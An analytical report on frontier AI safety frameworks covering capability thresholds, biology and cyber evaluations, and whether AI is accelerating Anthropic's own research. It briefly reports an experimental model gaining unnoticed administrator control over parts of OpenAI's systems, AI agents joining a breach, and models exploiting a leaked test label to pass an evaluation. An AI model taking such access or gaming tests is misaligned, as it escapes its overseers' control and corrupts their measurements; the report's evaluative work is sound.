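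The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so current knowledge seems enough to avoid much of the shortfall. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the judgement behind the cost ratio of 50 in the example above.

The main complaint is that these policies are vague. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. Readers therefore can't predict what a company will do, or check afterwards whether it kept its promise.

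The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, so a company with strict habits but a short policy would score badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to develop the scheme behind the criteria. The complaint about wording is easier to check than the exact percentages, because anyone can read the policies. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

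### Fixed numbers, judgement and moving thresholds

Developers have good reasons not to base decisions on a single number. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or set off safeguards too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Scores on ordinary benchmarks can also vary with the harness. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied so much that a rule with a trigger at 80% would have been triggered under one harness but not another.

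But relying on judgement leaves the decision with a company that may lose money if it finds that its model has crossed the threshold. A possible compromise is to make a fixed score the default trigger and require a published, independently reviewed argument for overriding it. Anthropic's current policy does only part of this. It requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, although the trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review.

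Companies also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and survive autonomously as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the level of ability it first described did not justify those safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed their security requirements to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since the February 2026 rewrite, and says the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

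OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, still described that update as future work. Two weeks later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical.

Revising a threshold may correct a mistake, since developers learn more about a danger as models approach it, but it may also spare a company an expensive obligation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that some commitments have become weaker without a clear justification, and argues that outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart unless companies publish their changes and reasons. Anthropic publishes a record of changes. A stricter practice would be to apply both the old and new wording to the same model and publish both results. If the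 model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why the safeguards it once promised are no longer necessary.

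## Thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the cyber rating partly on supervised tests in which Astra broke into real, well-protected software. The biology rating is a precaution, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change it.

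### What the biology and chemistry thresholds describe

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared six companies' policies and found that they use slight variations of the same threshold. A model crosses it if the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. Some companies add a higher threshold for help with new threats.

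Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its earlier policy grouped these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones in the thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current policy | CB-1: known chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: novel chemical or biological weapons |
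| Anthropic, policy in force in May 2025 | CBRN-3: "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons | CBRN-4: substantially increase what a moderately resourced state programme with expert teams could develop |
| OpenAI | High: give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they could not otherwise get) in creating a known threat | Critical: enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |

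The policies compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI's uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon's uses whatever else is publicly available, including rival chatbots.

The labels don't match across companies either. In May 2025, a model that made it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon would have counted as Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI. No company has defined "significant" help precisely, so each has to use its own judgement.

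The Frontier Model Forum also points out that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since a person would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

### Written tests and expert probing

Developers look for evidence in written tests, probing by specialists, and controlled trials of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Written tests are the quickest to repeat for each new model.

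OpenAI used four of these tests to check Astra against the High threshold. The company believes novices are held back mainly by a lack of hands-on skill and by not knowing why an experiment has failed, so the questions focus on these problems. For three of the tests, the indicative threshold is roughly the score that only the top fifth of specialists reach. For the multiple-choice test, it is the score someone would get by giving the specialists' most common answer to each question.

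| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra, refusals counted as failures | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Faults in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests if refusals count as successes. OpenAI counts them this way to get a cautious upper estimate. The multiple-choice result depends on how refusals are counted. The percentages imply that Astra got about 38 of the 60 questions right, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. If the refused questions are left out, its score is 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on assuming that Astra would have answered every refused question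 correctly, although it may have refused the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated. Astra's scores mean OpenAI can't rule out that the model has reached the High threshold, but they don't show how much a novice would gain from using it.

To assess Astra against the Critical threshold, OpenAI had it predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. In one of the four tasks, Astra had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI treats these tasks as easier and safer stand-ins for designing something dangerous, so failing them helps rule out that ability. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, and it drew on a survey of only 14 outside experts to set them for the three newest tests.

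OpenAI retired an older test for this threshold partly because its design leaked information. Models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told that each set contained only one such protein. Some early versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software, which contained "single_true".

Specialists who question a model directly can judge things that an answer key doesn't cover, such as whether its ideas are new or practical. According to thezvi, two leading experts who examined the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, found it weak overall at thinking up threats, though two opinions are thin evidence.

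### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

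The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the easiest of the three, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

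Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This suggests that AI helped somewhat, but the researchers added the combined analysis afterwards, so it carries less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

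The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. If AI had multiplied the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by 1.42, about seven people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. A trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

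The participants' records suggest why models that outperform experts on written tests helped novices so little. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and a novice may not recognise these mistakes. Questions written by experts also use technical terms that a novice might not know to ask about. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

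### What the trial can show about later models

The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't reliably indicate large uplift. This is also true for newer models, because a better score still doesn't show whether a beginner can get useful help from the model and apply it in the lab.

But the size of the benefit could have changed a great deal since 2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last week. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using AI models. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to the models and novices of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

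The work was in some ways easier than it would be outside the trial, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people attempt them separately. So finishing the sequence would not have proved that someone could carry out a whole project alone. Repeating the trial with newer models would be more informative than another written test, particularly if more of the internet group could finish.

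### From single challenges to simulated networks

Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic, because testers can have a model attack a copy of a real system on an isolated computer. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in one system and retrieve hidden text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

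A real attack on a company involves many such steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, or cyber range, with an attack of 32 steps that it estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

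AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these results alone don't establish which model is better. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete.

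AISI's networks have no active defenders, lack common security tools and don't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. If each of the attack's 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped it, a model would avoid being stopped only 19% of the time (0.95³²), and a success rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

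AISI also tracks progress on shorter, self-contained tasks using time horizons, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

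It is hard to say how much better, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limited each attempt at these tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

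### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It responded by training the model to refuse harmful requests, using software to look for misuse, and taking action against accounts that attempt it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave all three models in that family the same rating in July. By September, models had saturated both automated tests that OpenAI had used to assess the High level, and OpenAI retired the tests.

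A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

One benchmark OpenAI used to assess this tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects contamination. On one item, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

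OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On those disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The drop from 100% on the original benchmark exaggerates the effect of contamination, because that benchmark counts a model's best result in five attempts. If each attempt independently had a 31.5% chance of success, at least one in five would succeed 85% of the time.

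OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

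Irregular, an outside tester, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its experts' test covered two. The Critical rating therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as "many" and "hardened". That judgement seems reasonable, since breaking into the official release of a well-protected browser is strong evidence, but outsiders can't fully check it because OpenAI has withheld the product names until the flaws are fixed.

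OpenAI began responding in August, before it reached that judgement, by strengthening the model's encryption and monitoring all its agentic work, including in training. After confirming the rating, it initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

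GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the recent flaws, but Infobae reports that Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI tightened the default limits again, which made the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. OpenAI's ratings can't show further gains because they have no level above Critical, and thezvi suggests adding one.

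### How quickly events can check a rating

A cyber test can be almost the same as the act it is meant to predict. If a model breaks into the current version of a browser, testers know within hours, and the browser's maker can confirm the flaw. Biology tests have to use written questions or harmless substitutes, because nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon. They are also slower; the 2025 trial ran for eight weeks, and its results came out six months later.

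Real incidents already provide a check on the cyber tests. In April, AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended system. In July, about 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, its top level, so serious harm did not require a model at that level. The same report says that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's systems, and that staff did not notice immediately.

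These incidents show that models can cause damage outside a purpose-built test range, but they don't measure ability precisely, since nobody had set the difficulty of the targets in advance. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

In biology, a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a model has not raised the risk of an attack. Suppose a model doubled the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 90% without the model and 82% with it, so a decade without one would barely help distinguish the two cases. Waiting for an attack as evidence would mean accepting the harm that the threshold is supposed to prevent.

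Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. The next month, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent as High because it could potentially help a novice cause severe harm, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI has kept its leading models at that level for 16 months. The question about Astra's cyber rating took 25 days to settle.

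A High rating in biology therefore doesn't prove that a model gives novices the help the threshold describes. The 2025 trial also didn't give OpenAI a good reason to withdraw the rating, because it tested older models and could not rule out a more than twofold benefit.

The rating also protects people only if the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90%. Testers can measure refusals within days, so the evidence is much better on how well the safeguards work than on how much a novice could do without them.

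## The threshold at which AI speeds up AI research

Developers set thresholds for how much a model speeds up their own research because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability forward and leave less time to prepare safeguards. This speedup is much harder to measure, though, than how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which a company can find out within days. Nobody sees how fast the research would have gone without the model.

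### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest one it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
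- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, hardware and algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, so effective computing power, which counts both, grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive would probably not double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

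The July revision clarified that a company has not crossed the threshold if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year on some index, as they always have, but would now improve by only 5 without AI. AI has doubled the rate, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is weak evidence of that.

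For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and to write risk reports that outsiders review.

### Research tasks, staff reports and shares of the work

Tests made of research tasks are the easiest evidence to repeat, but Anthropic's best ones have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Even a good score would show only that a model can do certain pieces of research, not how much sooner a team finishes when the model does them.

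A controlled trial could measure that directly by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI and which without. METR has run trials of this kind with software developers. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial likely understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

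Surveys avoid these problems, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both can be true if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing without it.

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the result as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised a more formal staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and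 framing when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report.

It also matters what a productivity multiple means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. A company would have to find its AI as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. The essay described such a gain as very unlikely at the time.

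Another kind of evidence is the share of the work that AI does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main software. But AI could write 90% of the code without speeding up research if engineers spent all the time they saved on reviewing it.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. AI often writes longer code, so the true gain could be smaller. Kwa notes that some METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

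### The slope of a capability index

Anthropic's threshold is about the pace of progress, which none of this evidence measures. The company therefore also maintains AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If scores rise twice as steeply as before, capabilities are improving twice as fast, at least on the kinds of tasks the benchmarks cover.

In its main analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. These three models, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training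 between July and October.

Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued as before. METR could also use the date a model became available to most employees, which can be long before its release.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the slope because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR thinks most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Equal steps on a capability index need not mean equal progress, so a threshold defined by a ratio of slopes depends on the choice of scale.

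The result also depends on which models METR includes. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compares the recent slope with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If it rose by 13 points a year during the fastest earlier run of three model generations, the ratio that matters for the policy would be about 1.5.

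Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress since 2023, and the best fit used separate trends for models that reason before answering and models that don't. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. That could explain much of the acceleration in 2024 without any help from AI in research. It is a weaker explanation for a change at Anthropic in late 2025, because reasoning models were well established by then.

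### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To look beyond the index, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined records of training, staffing, computing power and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

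Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval for the index because they weighed all the evidence, including its possible faults.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is convincing for a single breakthrough, which would raise the index once without changing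 how fast it rises afterward, but less so for hiring, which can continue. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% estimate also makes it less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate would have reached 1.2 without AI. The present rate is then about 1.7 times what it would have been without AI (2/1.2). On a strict reading, Anthropic would need a rate of 2.4, double 1.2, to cross the threshold. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, so a forecast of further acceleration could be enough.

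METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Staff told METR that AI currently speeds up research mainly by assisting people. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas.

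Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi infers that the index is only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the hidden part is stronger. The hidden part may be stronger, but METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

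METR disclosed two other facts that bear on how far to trust the assessment. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged, too, that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

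### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was speeding up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the report's private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

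METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. It suggests that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

That criticism seems fair. The public statement matched the company's central estimate, but no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If we treat the interval for the index as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40%, before counting other sources of error. In biology, developers have added safeguards because they couldn't rule out a capability, and by that standard Anthropic would have acted in August.

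Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. It said in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in early November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to the assessment on the day it came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

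It is reasonable to worry that disclosing the methods behind the acceleration would give competitors a roadmap. That worry seems to apply less to a summary figure such as the company's central estimate, because competitors would learn little from it about how to achieve the same acceleration.

### From doubled progress to research labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her main argument is that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

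In Anthropic's own example, hardware and algorithms normally each contribute a threefold gain in a year, for a ninefold total. Doubling the pace requires two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If hardware still contributes only threefold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, which is three years of their normal progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must speed up by about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

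Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour, and experiments need computing power. Cotra assumes the simple economic formula

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9. She raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The extra labour here comes from people doing everything faster, which is worth more than an equal increase in staff because additional employees would have to coordinate with each other.

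The answer is sensitive to METR's two most uncertain numbers. The table keeps Anthropic's example and Cotra's formula but omits her final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall acceleration | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour gain if AI caused all of it | Labour gain if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9-fold | 4.6-fold |
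| 3 times | 5 times | 25-fold | 7.7-fold |

At METR's central estimates, the gain is about 4.6-fold, near the bottom of Cotra's range. The formula affects the result about as much as the estimates do. The gain would be 3.1-fold if labour counts for two-thirds of research instead of half, and 9.8-fold if it counts for one-third. If Anthropic had also doubled the computing power for experiments beyond its usual growth, the 4.6-fold labour gain would fall to 2.3-fold. METR's finding about training doesn't show whether it did, because experiments use a separate part of the company's computing power.

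The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is a much poorer substitute for human effort than that. If labour substituted for experiments as poorly as AI does for human effort, and the two mattered equally, no amount of labour alone could double the pace of research. Anthropic's acceleration would then need another explanation, such as AI choosing better experiments or making each one cheaper.

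Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and an estimate that could easily be 3 or 20 will often be close to another number by chance. She is still right that a doubling of progress implies researchers are getting several times as much done, unless computing power for experiments grew much faster or AI caused little of the acceleration.

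### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year if acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Suppose research gets harder at a rate that a company can normally offset by doubling its labour every year through hiring. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, the company uses up two years of ideas in one, so labour has to quadruple each year to sustain the new pace. Hiring still only doubles it, so the gain from AI must also double each year, for example from fourfold at the start to eightfold a year later. Progress accelerates again if the gain from AI grows faster than that, and falls back towards its old rate if the gain grows more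 slowly.

The Slack polls are the least reliable evidence available, although their figures doubled in a few months and would settle the matter if taken literally. Another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd of the research group 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Zvi reports that it projects Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps coming close to full automation by the end of that year. The last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the earlier ones, so a curve fitted to the early part of the process is a poor guide to its end.

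### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam objects in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that AI does far worse on real research than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their staff gave to AI. Naam estimates from these rates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from Epoch index scores are 33 times as long as Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

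In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's through these two points crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's estimate. The gap between benchmarks and real work is therefore large at either success rate, but the 16-minute figure makes the results sound worse than they are because it requires 80% success. Success also falls slowly as tasks get longer. If agents had a constant chance of failing in each minute, doubling the task length would reduce a 46% success rate to 21%, rather than the observed 35%. Much of the failure probably comes from something other than length, such as unclear instructions.

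Naam's evidence is strong against claims that AI can already carry out week-long research projects alone. It is weaker against METR's conclusion, which is about how fast the models improve with people in charge. An agent that completes a three-hour task less than half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. The evidence counts more against a tenfold gain in labour, because it is hard to see how researchers could do everything ten times as fast with agents that fail most half-day tasks.

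Inside OpenAI, agents' 80% horizon on the company's own tasks grew slowly from June to October. If AI research there were already speeding itself up, one might expect faster growth. But five months is a short period, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, could be in a different position. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He also suspects that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which would not last.

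OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, High for self-improvement. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. A model could do that without doubling the pace of progress, so the rating doesn't show that OpenAI has reached Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's Critical level is more similar to that threshold, but harder to reach. A model must either fully automate AI research or, for several months in a row, produce a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
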